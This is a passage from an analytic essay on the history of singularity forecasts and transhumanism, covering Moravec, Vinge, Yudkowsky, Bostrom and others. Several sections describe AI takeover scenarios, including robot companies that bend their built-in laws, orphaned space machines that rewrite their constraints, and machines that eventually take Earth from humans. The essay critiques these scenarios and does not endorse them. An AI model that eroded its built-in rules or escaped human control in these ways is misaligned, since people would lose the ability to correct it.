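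The semiconductor figure is weaker evidence against a runaway than it sounds. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so an eighteen-fold fall means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. Yudkowsky's series still reaches infinity in a finite time if the increase is below 100 per cent. At 14 per cent, it takes about four years and eight months instead of four years. Thorstad warns that even a small decline compounds over many cycles of self-improvement, but in the series the researchers' speed compounds faster. This calculation assumes that research is only thinking and that the next doublings will be like the past ones. The second assumption seems unlikely to hold for chips that are approaching physical limits. Still, the finding that ideas get harder to find does not show that a runaway would fail, because that depends on how much harder they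 get at each step.

His argument from bottlenecks is stronger. If programmers can speed up without limit the parts of an algorithm that take nine-tenths of its running time, but cannot speed up the rest, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Likewise, the six months of manufacture in the example above are a quarter of the original two years, so doublings can never come more than four times as often as they did at first. Eugene Leitl had pointed to a similar bottleneck in 1996, when he complained to the list that processors were improving while the rate at which they could fetch data from memory was "rising hardly at all". He also thought that computer power had nearly stopped doubling, but it kept doubling for many more years.

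It is also unclear what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would be. In computer chess, people can measure both the hardware and the result. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published a graph in which the best programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rise in a nearly straight line over more than thirty years while computing power grows exponentially. This is weaker support for Thorstad than it appears, because steady growth in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. A player who is 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. Until there is a natural scale for general intelligence, neither side can say whether it is growing linearly or explosively.

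Thorstad makes a good case against expecting intelligence to become infinite, or nearly so within months. His case is much weaker against forecasts of slower growth. By his own arithmetic, a machine whose ability doubled every two years would be a thousand times more capable after twenty years, and people would have trouble distinguishing that from the end of human-led history.

### How much computing does a brain do?

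Most of the dates depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the most careful one came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He began with the retina, because scientists understand what it does. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calculated as follows:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second.
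2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second.

The weak step is the last one, which assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina, and that programmers could replace it with equally efficient code. They can do this for the retina because they know it finds edges, so they can write a short program that does the same without simulating the cells. Nobody could write the equivalent program for the parts of the brain that plan a holiday or understand a joke.

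The answer also depends on whether one scales by size or by number of neurons. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate that used the number of neurons and came to 10^13, ten times lower. Simulating the cells themselves would take far more computing power. In 1985 John Stevens wrote in *Byte* that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second of one retinal nerve cell's activity, according to a passage quoted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, an online discussion that shares its title with a paper by Moravec.

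Yudkowsky's figure of 10^17 is a thousand times Moravec's, but a thousandfold error is ten doublings of computing power, so it moves the date by only fifteen to twenty years. A forecast can therefore get the hardware date roughly right even when its reasoning about the brain is poor.

### The dates against the record

The hardware forecasts have held up well. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that the necessary power would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia launched a graphics card at about $1,600 that can perform some 80 trillion calculations a second, close to Moravec's threshold of 10^14. Yudkowsky calculated that his higher threshold of 10^17 would be reached in 2021. The largest machines, at least, reached it early, when the American supercomputer Summit passed it in 2018.

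But the predicted doublings did not follow. According to the series, computing power should have become infinite in 2025. The forecast failed at the point Hanson had identified in his 1996 reply, because a computer with the raw power of a brain could not yet do a researcher's job. What happens once computers can do that job remains an open question.

Yudkowsky's other date, 2010, was a deadline, so it should not count as a failed prediction of superintelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to complete a self-improving AI by then, and preferably by 2005, but he called this "not the most likely date". He chose it because he feared that somebody would otherwise destroy humanity with nanotechnology first, and he thought that people could not count on having until 2020. The project missed its 2010 deadline, and nanotechnology had not destroyed humanity by 2020. In 1998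 he had also claimed that with a brain's worth of computing power and support on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he never received, he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such things within thirty years. In a 2003 note, Vinge still thought the range reasonable. Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and about four years remain until the end of his range. Kurzweil's best-known dates, 2029 for human-level machines and 2045 for the Singularity, are still ahead. So is 2050, when Moravec expected robot brains to "start rivaling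 human intelligence", as he wrote in *Rise of the Robots*.

Vinge, unusually, also described how he might be wrong. In replying to his 1998 critics, he imagined a world in which the usefulness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of power adds the same small amount of usefulness. Large systems would keep failing because of their complexity, and there would be no Singularity. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) lists some symptoms of such a world, including failed large software projects and demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's law.

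He also named a symptom of the opposite outcome. He suggested that if engineers moved from deterministic programming to something more like biology, the most powerful systems might be best described as animals in ten or fifteen years. He called this "more-than-usually-errant speculation", but it is probably his best forecast. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network trained on examples won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and engineers now train the most capable AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Demand for hardware has not fallen behind either.

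The premise that was missing in 2021 is now partly in place. In 2026 AI developers use AI systems to write code and do some of the research for the next generation of systems, while people still set the direction. These systems do more than the chip-design tools that Sullivan described in 1998, but less than in the series, where computers are the researchers. The time between equal improvements would be a better measure of whether a runaway has begun than the share of the work machines do, because engineers' tools improved for decades while Moore's law kept its old pace. In a runaway, that time would have to shrink as machines take over more of the research, and keep shrinking after the thinking has become fast and most of the remaining time goes on building data centres and waiting for experiments.

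## Why did Hans Moravec want robots to inherit the world?

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power because he wanted to know when robots could take over from people, and he was looking forward to it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw the human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". He knew that robots were still primitive. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile by the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, he described a robot that he had got working in 1979 after ten years of trying. It took five hours to travel 90 feet and reached its goal three times out of four.

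He welcomed such machines because he thought of them as humanity's children, and parents should want their children to go further than they did.

### Culture overtakes genes

The argument begins with two ways people inherit information, through genes and through culture. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) compared DNA to a tape of about a billion bits, which evolution had taken at least three billion years to write. People keep culture in their brains, libraries and computers. A girl gets her blood group from her parents' genes, but she learns from other people to boil river water before drinking it. It would take many generations of deaths for people to evolve stomachs that could cope with the water, while the advice can cross a continent in a year.

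Culture still depends on people, because a book on clean water has no effect until somebody reads it. But Moravec saw machines doing more of this work every year. Once they could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had used the term for his theory that the first living things were clay crystals, and that the organic molecules that formed on them later replaced them. If Cairns-Smith was right, life had already changed its material once, and Moravec expected it to happen again.

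The argument is plausible as an account of what machines may come to do, but it doesn't show that they would be our descendants. A library that repaired itself would preserve human culture without being anyone's child. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) answered that intelligent machines would "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". Adoption partly supports him, because parents who adopt a daughter pass on their language, skills and values but none of their genes, and she is no less their daughter. But she is also human, so although adoption shows that a child doesn't need her parents' genes, it doesn't show that a child could be any kind of thing.

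Moravec had other reasons for wanting a change. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, the novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) quoted Moravec's complaint that people are "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture". Moravec regretted that so much of what a person learns dies with her. He also told Platt that a comet, a disease or an unstable sun would sooner or later kill everyone who had stayed biological. He was bored with human life as well, which he called "the same old human soap opera", and asked, "Do we really want more of what we have now?"

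### Four generations of robots

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec expected general-purpose robots to develop through four generations of about ten years each and reach human level by 2040.

| Generation | Comparable animal | New ability | Moravec's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reptile | Seeing, moving and handling objects | Works in a kitchen, but needs new software if part of the workspace is too small |
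| Second | Mammal | Learning from success and failure | Makes several false starts in the same kitchen, then finds its own solution |
| Third | Primate | Simulating the world | Watches someone do a job and works out how to copy it |
| Fourth | Human | Reasoning about the simulation | Hears that the bath is running, foresees a flood and turns off the tap |

Moravec put seeing and moving first because they had proved harder to give machines than reasoning. In 1994 his university had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could pick up the pieces as well as an average person. He explained that our ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, and perhaps a hundred thousand at reasoning. He planned to develop the older skills in robots and expected the rest of the AI industry to supply the reasoning.

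Third-generation robots would be able to try things out in simulation, the ability Vinge thought had put people so far ahead of other animals. A fourth-generation robot could act on an order as general as "make a smarter robot". From then on, robots would design their own successors.

### A pension for the whole human race

Long before that, robots would put people out of work, and Moravec did not think people could live for long by selling services to one another. Today a barber buys bread from a baker, who spends some of that money on haircuts. If a robot bakes the bread instead, the barber still pays for it, but the robot does not buy haircuts, so the money does not come back to him. The robot's owner could still hire the barber, but Moravec doubted voters would put up with a small class of idle, hereditary rich.

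Moravec proposed taxing robot companies and paying out the money through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that redistribution was the only answer, "despite my free-market reflexes". He thought poor countries could live off robot factories as Kuwait lives off its oil. He expected people to adapt easily to idleness, since hunter-gatherers in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon.

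Humans would stay in charge because only they could vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build robots that enjoyed it. The companies would depend on human customers for their income. A company's powerful planning modules would work out what it could do, while much simpler modules set its goals. People would write human rights and company law into these simpler modules. If a company went wrong anyway, built-in police clauses would make the others suppress it. Antitrust rules would force any company that grew too large to split up.

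Some people would want to turn themselves into powerful robots. Moravec would let them if they gave up their legal standing as humans, including the vote and the pension, and left Earth with a severance payment.

Platt objected that this was one set of rules to deal with robots that broke another set, and that the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws that controlled them, and that this would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". In his 1994 talk, he had already expected robot companies to find "creative interpretations of the laws", which people would have to correct by adjusting the wording. This works only while people can still recognise a bad interpretation and act on it.

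### Leaving Earth and coming back

Moravec did not expect the retirement to last forever. High taxes on dangerous facilities would push companies' research out to the asteroids, where there is plenty of sunlight and raw material. If one of these companies then went bankrupt and left its research division running in space, nobody would supervise it any more. The division could rewrite itself, so its built-in laws would gradually weaken. Moravec told Platt that the result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

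Moravec called these orphaned machines "Exes", and used the same name for the former humans who had left Earth. The Exes would trade and cooperate, but they would also compete for matter and energy, and one that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten". He thought this might happen routinely to people who stayed too long on Earth. A few might get away, like newly hatched turtles racing to the sea as birds swoop down on them.

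Eventually the machines in space would want Earth. Moravec told Platt that he did not expect humanity to last long after that, but that the takeover would be "swift and painless". In his story, the human era ends after a bankruptcy, without any rebellion. He also expected the machines to be curious about their origins and to re-create people in simulations, which would take very little of their resources. In a passage that Blair printed from Moravec's next book, a growing bubble of computation records the old universe as it consumes it, and the creatures inside carry on living without noticing.

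### Moving a mind into a machine

People who did not want the machines to leave them behind could upload themselves. Moravec set out the procedure in *Dualism Through Reductionism*:

1. The patient lies awake in an operating room, next to a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon opens the skull.
2. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that imitates them. The program receives the same signals as the neurons.
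3. The surgeon fits tiny switches around the clump. By pressing a button, the patient can put the program in place of the neurons, and by releasing it she can switch back.
4. When she is satisfied that she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the neurons.
5. The surgeon repeats this with neighbouring clumps until the whole mind runs on the computer.
6. The surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

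The patient never loses consciousness or her train of thought. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing them in clumps of 100 would require her to approve some 860 million replacements. At one a second, day and night, this would take 27 years, so in practice she would test a few clumps and trust the surgeon with the rest.

Moravec also proposed other ways to transfer a mind to a computer. A person might wear a computer for most of her life while it learned to imitate her, and it could take over when she died. Or surgeons might cut the bundle of nerves between the two halves of her brain and connect both ends to a computer. The computer would monitor the signals, begin to add its own, and slowly take over as the brain aged. After either transfer, she could think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies of herself, travel by laser beam, and swap memories with other people.

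### Is the copy the same person?

Moravec also described a quick version for squeamish readers, in which a machine scans the whole brain at once and makes "a new you". He fairly stated the obvious objection that the copy may sincerely believe it is me and have a wonderful time exploring the universe under my name, but that is no comfort if the scan killed me.

Moravec answered that the objection rests on a mistaken view he called "body identity", that a person is the stuff of a particular body. He proposed "pattern identity" instead, which defines a person as the pattern and process in her head and body. He wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which is still one message when it is printed in thousands of books. By this reasoning, two copies are one person when they wake up and become two people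 as their experiences diverge, so destroying one immediately kills nobody, but destroying one after a year is murder.

The analogy assumes that people are more like sentences than like billiard balls, which is what Moravec needed to show. Two new billiard balls may be exactly alike, but someone who smashes one cannot say that it survives in the other. Suppose a woman steps out of the scanner and hears that her copy woke up next door a second ago, so the technician will now kill her. Moravec would say that she loses a second's worth of memories, and that her terror is left over from the time when everyone had only one body. Most people in her position would probably not be persuaded. Still, body identity also has a problem, because a living body replaces much of its material over the years and nobody thinks that the owner has died.

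The slow surgery seems much less like dying than the quick scan, because the patient's thinking never stops. But under pattern identity that makes no difference, because a faithful copy is as good as the original however it is made. A reader could accept the surgery because it keeps one continuous process going and still refuse the scan, so Moravec's most persuasive example supports a weaker claim than the one he was making.

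In *Uploading*, now kept in an anarchist library, John Filiss suggested that uploading might be the most perfect way yet devised of wiping out the human race, even if nobody intended it. He also argued against Moravec by quoting his 1993 concession in *Extropy* that a mind fully adapted to life in a computer "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

### Why uploading hardly mattered to him

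Moravec recommended uploading, but he did not think it would save anybody for good. In his view, an immortal has to keep up with its competitors, so it replaces old skills and outdated memories until nothing of the original is left. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), the political scientist Charles Rubin quoted Moravec's admission that the main benefit of a mind transplant was "to temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans".

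Moravec concluded that it made "no ultimate difference" whether machines carried our heritage forward alone or together with uploaded people, because competition would mould both into the same kind of being, "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves". He thought people should embrace change because it was inevitable, and because doing so would improve their chances of survival and bring interesting discoveries sooner. The passage appeared on the Extropians list in a message headed *Moravec article available*.

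The idea that competition shapes every long-lived mind in the same way, whatever it started from, undermines the argument from inheritance. If so, nothing particular to humans would survive, and robots would be our heirs only in the sense of coming after us. It would also make no difference whether the survivors came from Earth or another planet, or whether they had murdered the people who built them.

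In 1994 Moravec suggested a partial solution: Exes might divide their minds into a detailed design, which they changed constantly, and a "constitution" of basic principles, which they rarely changed. Former companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and former humans would probably stay decent, because a good reputation is very valuable among immortals. But he added that constitutions would evolve too, as beings with less successful ones died out. Honesty towards equals could survive this process because it is useful, but kindness towards slow, powerless humans on Earth is not useful in the same way, and his account gives no other reason for it to last.

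### Two companion arguments

Marvin Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, arrived at the same image through medicine. Centuries of better health care had let more people grow old, but the longest lives still ended at around 115 years. Minsky proposed using nanotechnology to replace each part of the body as it failed, and eventually the brain. He thought a person's knowledge would take up surprisingly little storage. In memory experiments, people sustained a learning rate of no more than about two bits a second. At that rate, someone learning twelve hours a day for a hundred years would acquire about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

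People who did all this would be turning themselves into machines, so Minsky saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's term "mind-children", and ended by writing, "Will robots inherit the earth? Yes, but they will be our children." This is less of a metaphor for people who replace their own brains than it is in Moravec's version, because the machine continues the person's life. But Minsky also used "mind-children" for new minds that people would design, which might think a million times faster than we do. He asked what these minds should know, how many of them people should make, and "who should decide their attributes?" He did not answer these questions.

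When Minsky tried his ideas out on several audiences, at least three-quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. This worried him, and he wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous.

Gregory Paul, an evolutionary biologist known for his pictures of dinosaurs, and Earl Cox, a consultant on artificial intelligence, based their argument on human misery. "First we suffer, then we die. This is the great human dilemma," they wrote in *Beyond Humanity* (1996), in a passage that Rubin quotes. They expected "a better and more competitive organism" to crowd people out, but they denied that humanity would end, because only its biological form would disappear. The publisher's announcement, which Enigl (1996) forwarded in *Reverse Engineering of God*, said that many people then alive would probably see machines replace human intelligence.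 It also quoted the book's first chapter, which describes copying the processes of the mind "for the purposes of personal immortality".

Suffering and death are good reasons to want better medicine, and perhaps uploading if it works. But they are poor reasons to want successors, because replacing people with healthier beings does not help the people who are replaced.

### Early critics

Leithauser enjoyed *Mind Children* and called it "thought-provoking on every page". But he said books about fast-moving technology often seem "undeservedly cheerful", and thought Moravec could be faulted for "scanting the darker psychological and moral implications" of his subject. He noticed, for instance, that Moravec first put "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks when writing about robots, then dropped the marks as though it were no longer an open question whether machines feel anything.

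Leithauser's best point was his suggestion that people might make themselves extinct on the day they made themselves immortal. A modern reader can follow *Gilgamesh* across thousands of years because she and its first audience share a helplessness in the face of death, a connection he suggested an immortal would lack. This worry is more interesting than the one about copies because it would apply even if pattern identity were true.

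Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was much harsher. Platt reports his complaint that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but gives none of his reasoning. The comparison is absurd as a judgement of Moravec's intentions, since Moravec wished nobody harm and wanted to pay everyone a pension. But Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family had left Berlin in 1936, had good reason to distrust a book that calmly describes an inferior population giving way to a superior one. A book written without ill will can still be dangerous if it teaches readers to see the people around them as out of date. Moravec's 1994 talk refers to "the original-model human race", and a draft that Platt read calls people "Earth's small-minded biological natives".

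Platt collected other reactions. The mathematician Roger Penrose had twice called some of Moravec's ideas "horrific", and the reviewer Poovan Murugesan accused him of "irresponsible optimism". Vinge said that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists, and added that he meant this as praise.

### How far does the comparison with children hold?

Human parents usually live alongside their children for decades, share their nature, and do much to shape their values. Only some of this applies to humans and Moravec's robots.

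Moravec did plan for humans and robots to coexist for a time. Humanity's retirement could last for generations, and he worked out in some detail who would pay for it and what would keep the robot companies obedient. But his comparison of robots to children doesn't fit the way the retirement ends. He told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. Parents would die of old age even if they had no children, whereas people in Moravec's story die because the machines want their planet. Rubin asked why "prey" was not a more likely word than "parent" for a competitor that had lost the evolutionary struggle, and Moravec's own image of hatchlings and hungry birds also suggests "prey".

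The simulations were supposed to make up for this, but they rely on pattern identity and on the machines' curiosity about their ancestors. Curiosity is weak protection, since people eat fish even though they study the fossils of early fish with great interest.

Moravec mostly assumed that robots would share our nature. His first generation of robots would have the brain of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine", and *The Age of Robots* (1993) calls such machines "literal-minded slaves". Most parents don't see their children that way, and wouldn't design them to enjoy having no vote. The later robots would share human culture, and this part of his view has held up better. The AI systems of the 2020s learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they take in far more human culture than a cleaning robot that learns from hearing "good!" and "bad!". But a system can know a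 culture without holding its values, just as a historian can understand what the Romans admired about the games without wanting to bring them back.

Moravec proposed concrete ways to shape the robots' values while they stayed on Earth. Owners would train them, laws would be built into them, and they would have to please customers. This is more deliberate than most human upbringing, but it also has to achieve more, because children are born with a capacity for affection that their parents did not have to design. Once the robots left Earth, there would be no voters, owners or customers to correct them, and Moravec had to assume that they would keep what people had taught them. He planned carefully for the years when humans would hold the vote and collect the taxes, but he offered little except the comparison with children for the time afterward, when people would be at the robots' mercy.

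## Did transhumanists want to be replaced or to be upgraded?

Most transhumanists wanted to be upgraded, whereas Moravec hoped that machines would take humanity's place. They wanted longer lives and better memories at first, and eventually minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of apes. The best evidence is the statements of aims that the movement's two main organisations published after consulting their members. These statements show what people were willing to sign, which may differ from what they privately expected.

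### What the founding documents asked for

In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) expected humans to become transhuman or posthuman themselves. He called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", a line Moravec could have written, but his next sentence is about speeding up "our move from human to a transhuman or posthuman condition". More also warned that recommending a book such as *Mind Children* did not imply full agreement with it.

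Self-transformation is one of his seven principles, and many of the methods he recommended for it were modest, such as meditation and better study techniques. Artificial intelligence comes tenth in his list of fifteen technologies that would speed up the change. He thought people would develop alongside their machines and finally integrate them "into ourselves in a posthuman synthesis".

More also rejected coercion, even for the supposed good of the whole, which rules out sacrificing people to a better species against their will. He objected to the faith that some outside force will solve our problems. His examples were God, the state and extraterrestrials. A superintelligence that ran the world on humanity's behalf looks like another such force, although More did not draw that conclusion.

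The World Transhumanist Association took a similar position in its founding declaration. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), a late draft posted to the Extropians list on 27 March, claimed a moral right "for those who so wish" to extend their mental and physical capacities, and stated, "We seek personal growth beyond our current biological limitations." Twelve days later, *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998) announced the finished text and offered a one-sentence definition of transhumanism for use in conversation, which ended with the idea that it is good to use rational methods "to overcome our biological limitations".

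The draft is less clear about extinction. Bostrom and his colleagues wrote that it would be tragic "if intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. But if machines killed everyone and went on thinking, intelligent life would still exist. Bostrom's later definition of an existential risk, which he repeats in his history, has the same gap. It describes a risk that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently curtail its potential. He probably chose the broad wording to cover posthumans as well as humans, but Moravec could have accepted both statements.

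In 2009, the organisation now called Humanity+ adopted a revised version of *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). The revised text opens with the hope of "broadening human potential", and its supporters advocate the well-being of humans, animals and any future artificial intellects, without favouring the machines.

Bostrom (2003) stated the wish to be upgraded most plainly, in the second edition of the association's *Transhumanist FAQ*: "Many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves." More than fifty people had commented on drafts of the first edition. Bostrom also warned that "posthuman" does not imply that no humans are left. But the word can include entirely artificial minds, so someone who looked forward to a posthuman future might have meant upgraded humans or artificial successors.

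Bostrom based his account of transhumanist values on the idea that humans can experience only a small part of what is possible. He thought other ways of living, thinking and feeling might be extremely worthwhile, so they should be explored. This alone does not justify upgrading anyone, since machines could explore them while people stayed as they were or died out. Bostrom therefore added that, ideally, everybody should have the chance to become posthuman.

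Bostrom supported this with a thought experiment in which someone painlessly kills all six billion people then alive and replaces them with six billion very similar people. He argued that this would be wrong because it would involve six billion involuntary deaths, and that replacing everyone with posthumans would be wrong for the same reason. The example is a convincing objection to killing people, but replacement doesn't have to involve killing. If people had fewer children each generation while machines multiplied, humanity could disappear without any additional involuntary deaths. Bostrom also thought that people might reasonably prefer future generations to be posthuman if posthumans would have better lives.

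### Improving people instead of building machines

Vinge had practical reasons for starting with people. He thought amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in designing a mind and researchers could build on the result instead of starting from scratch.

Some of the projects Vinge suggested needed no surgery, such as software that let a person and a computer guide each other through a problem, or chess tournaments open to teams of one human and one machine. Others involved direct links to the brain. He estimated that a link carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new high-speed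 channel might require having the electrodes in place while the brain was still growing, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge seems to have been wrong about which path was easier. The brain implants of the 2020s help some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, much as he hoped, but they do not make healthy people more intelligent, and AI has advanced much faster. However, he used "intelligence amplification" loosely enough to include a scientist with a good workstation, and by that standard anyone who works with an AI system today has an amplified mind.

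He had also hoped that this path would be safer, since people would be taking part in the change. By the end of his discussion he was no longer sure. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", whose members would still have instincts that evolved for deadly competition. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of merging people with machines in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He forecast that people would put more and more computing into their brains while engineers built machines that imitate the brain's design. He predicted that by 2099 humans and computers would no longer be clearly distinct, and most conscious beings would have no permanent body. The AI researcher Goertzel (2004) thought Kurzweil played down how radical this would be. He complained in *Encouraging a Positive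 Transcension* that Kurzweil's future sometimes seemed much like the present with better gadgets, artificial minds to talk to, and no death, disease or poverty.

If humans and computers became indistinguishable, a visitor in 2099 could not tell whether people had merged with machines or been replaced by them without learning how it had happened. Kurzweil's merger can therefore be better for people than Moravec's inheritance only in how it comes about, particularly in who gets to take part and whether they have a choice.

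### Sharing the same fate

A merger that only a few people could join would leave everyone else in the position Moravec had described. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) used a principle he called Globalism to try to exclude people who wanted this. It required a Singularitarian to be willing to share whatever fate she expected for most of humanity.

Yudkowsky used the word "posthumanist", not "Singularitarian", for someone who tries to bring about the Singularity believing that the first person to upload will control everything, and who plans to be that person. He compared "Singularitarian" with "libertarian", which means someone who wants liberty for a whole society, because a person who wants it only for himself might do better as a dictator.

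Globalism allows selfish motives. Someone may want to become a god, provided she believes that others can too. She may even believe that the Singularity will exterminate humanity, as long as she expects to die with everyone else. Yudkowsky included the principle in the definition because he feared that selfish or exclusive groups would take over the word and that people would then be right to call them Nazis.

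He himself preferred an outcome he called "Apotheosis", endless growth in mind and personality for every human being. He also doubted that a superintelligence would favour a few people, since the differences between humans would be too small to matter to such a powerful force. This may be true of a machine that forms its own view of people. But its builders would notice the differences, and if they could choose its goals, they could tell it whom to favour.

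Globalism stops people from risking other people's lives while keeping their own safe, but it doesn't give anyone else a say. A pilot who flies into a storm shares the danger with his passengers, but they may still object that he never asked them. This matters because Yudkowsky was prepared, at the time, to accept even human extinction as a possible consequence.

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected the disagreement to end in war. He called godlike machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that later this century people would divide into Cosmists, who would build artilects even at the risk of human extinction, and Terrans, who would fight to stop them. He thought the war could kill billions because of the weapons available by then.

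Most transhumanists would not fit into either camp, since they wanted neither to serve godlike machines nor to stop at the human level. De Garis put people who hoped to become artilects themselves in a third group, the Cyborgists, but he thought the Terrans would fear them just as much. A speck of sufficiently advanced computing material added to someone's brain would do so much more of the thinking than her neurons that she would be an artilect in human form. His forecast of a world war is a guess, but this imbalance between the machine and the neurons is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to avoid replacement by merging.

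### Can an upgraded person keep up?

The chess tournaments that Vinge proposed did take place, and they are a small test of whether people can keep up with machines by joining them. In 1998 the former world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players used computers. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were good at managing their programs. For a few years, a person and a computer together played better than either alone. Programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds very little, and a player who overrules the machine is usually making a mistake.

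In chess everyone agrees on the goal, which isn't true of most of life. A person who could add nothing to a machine's skill might still decide what it should do. That would be very valuable, but it is more like owning a company than having a bigger mind.

Speed is another difficulty. Suppose a brain takes a second to make a decision and a machine takes a thousandth of a second. A merged mind that consults its brain every time makes about one decision while the machine makes a thousand. Even if it consults the brain only once in every thousand decisions, it still takes about twice as long as the machine. Competition would create constant pressure to consult the brain less.

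Uploading would remove this handicap, because the whole mind could run at machine speed. Bostrom also expected large improvements to be easier to make in an upload than in a living brain. But an upload starts with the design of a human mind, while engineers could design a new mind for the task. To keep up, the upload might have to rewrite so much of itself that little of the original design remained. Moravec had reached the same conclusion when he predicted that competition would make uploaded people and robots similar to each other.

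### What about people who say no?

More and Bostrom wanted enhancement to be voluntary, so some people would presumably refuse it. The law professor George Annas and two colleagues expected this to lead to genocide. Bostrom recounts that in 2002 they proposed making inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity, because posthumans might see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people might attack first.

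Bostrom replied in the FAQ that modern societies already protect people of very unequal abilities. The tallest 90 per cent could in principle join together and kill the shortest tenth, but they don't. He also expected a continuous range of enhancements rather than two separate species. This is a reasonable answer about people who have better memories or live to 150. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because short people can vote, carry guns and understand what tall people are planning. Bostrom recognised the difference and wrote that anyone who builds a superintelligence should make friendliness to humans its top goal. People who declined to change would then depend on a machine's goals, although upgrading was supposed to help people avoid that dependence.

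Biological humans could lose out even if nobody attacked them. Bostrom pointed out that uploads could reproduce very quickly by copying themselves, so resources might soon become scarce unless somebody regulated the copying. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber the people on Earth after 33 days. Existing computers could not run that many, but the uploads would have good reason to build more, and running those would take land and energy.

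Goertzel tried to protect human choice with a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth. He had started with the goal of maximising happiness and growth in the universe, but admitted that by this standard humans were "basically begging to be transcended", so he added choice as a third goal. He still weighed choice against the other two, and if two beings wanted incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall. A farmer would therefore probably lose their land to a superintelligence that could use it to produce more of both.

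### Growing into someone else

Vinge found a problem even in the best case, where everyone can join, nobody has to, competition is mild, and "humans themselves would become their own successors". He argued that a mind of fixed size cannot live forever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". To stay alive as a person, it would have to grow. But when it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

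If a woman's mind doubled in size every ten years and she never lost a memory, her original mind would make up less than a thousandth of the whole after a century and less than a millionth after two. All of it would still be there, as Vinge assumed, but it might have about as much influence on what she wants as one afternoon at nursery school has on an adult.

Bostrom described a widely accepted version of pattern identity, which also requires that a person's earlier self help cause her later one. Her memories and this chain of causes might last for thousands of years. Her values are also part of the pattern, but they are less secure, because she could make many small revisions that each seemed sensible and together changed them enormously.

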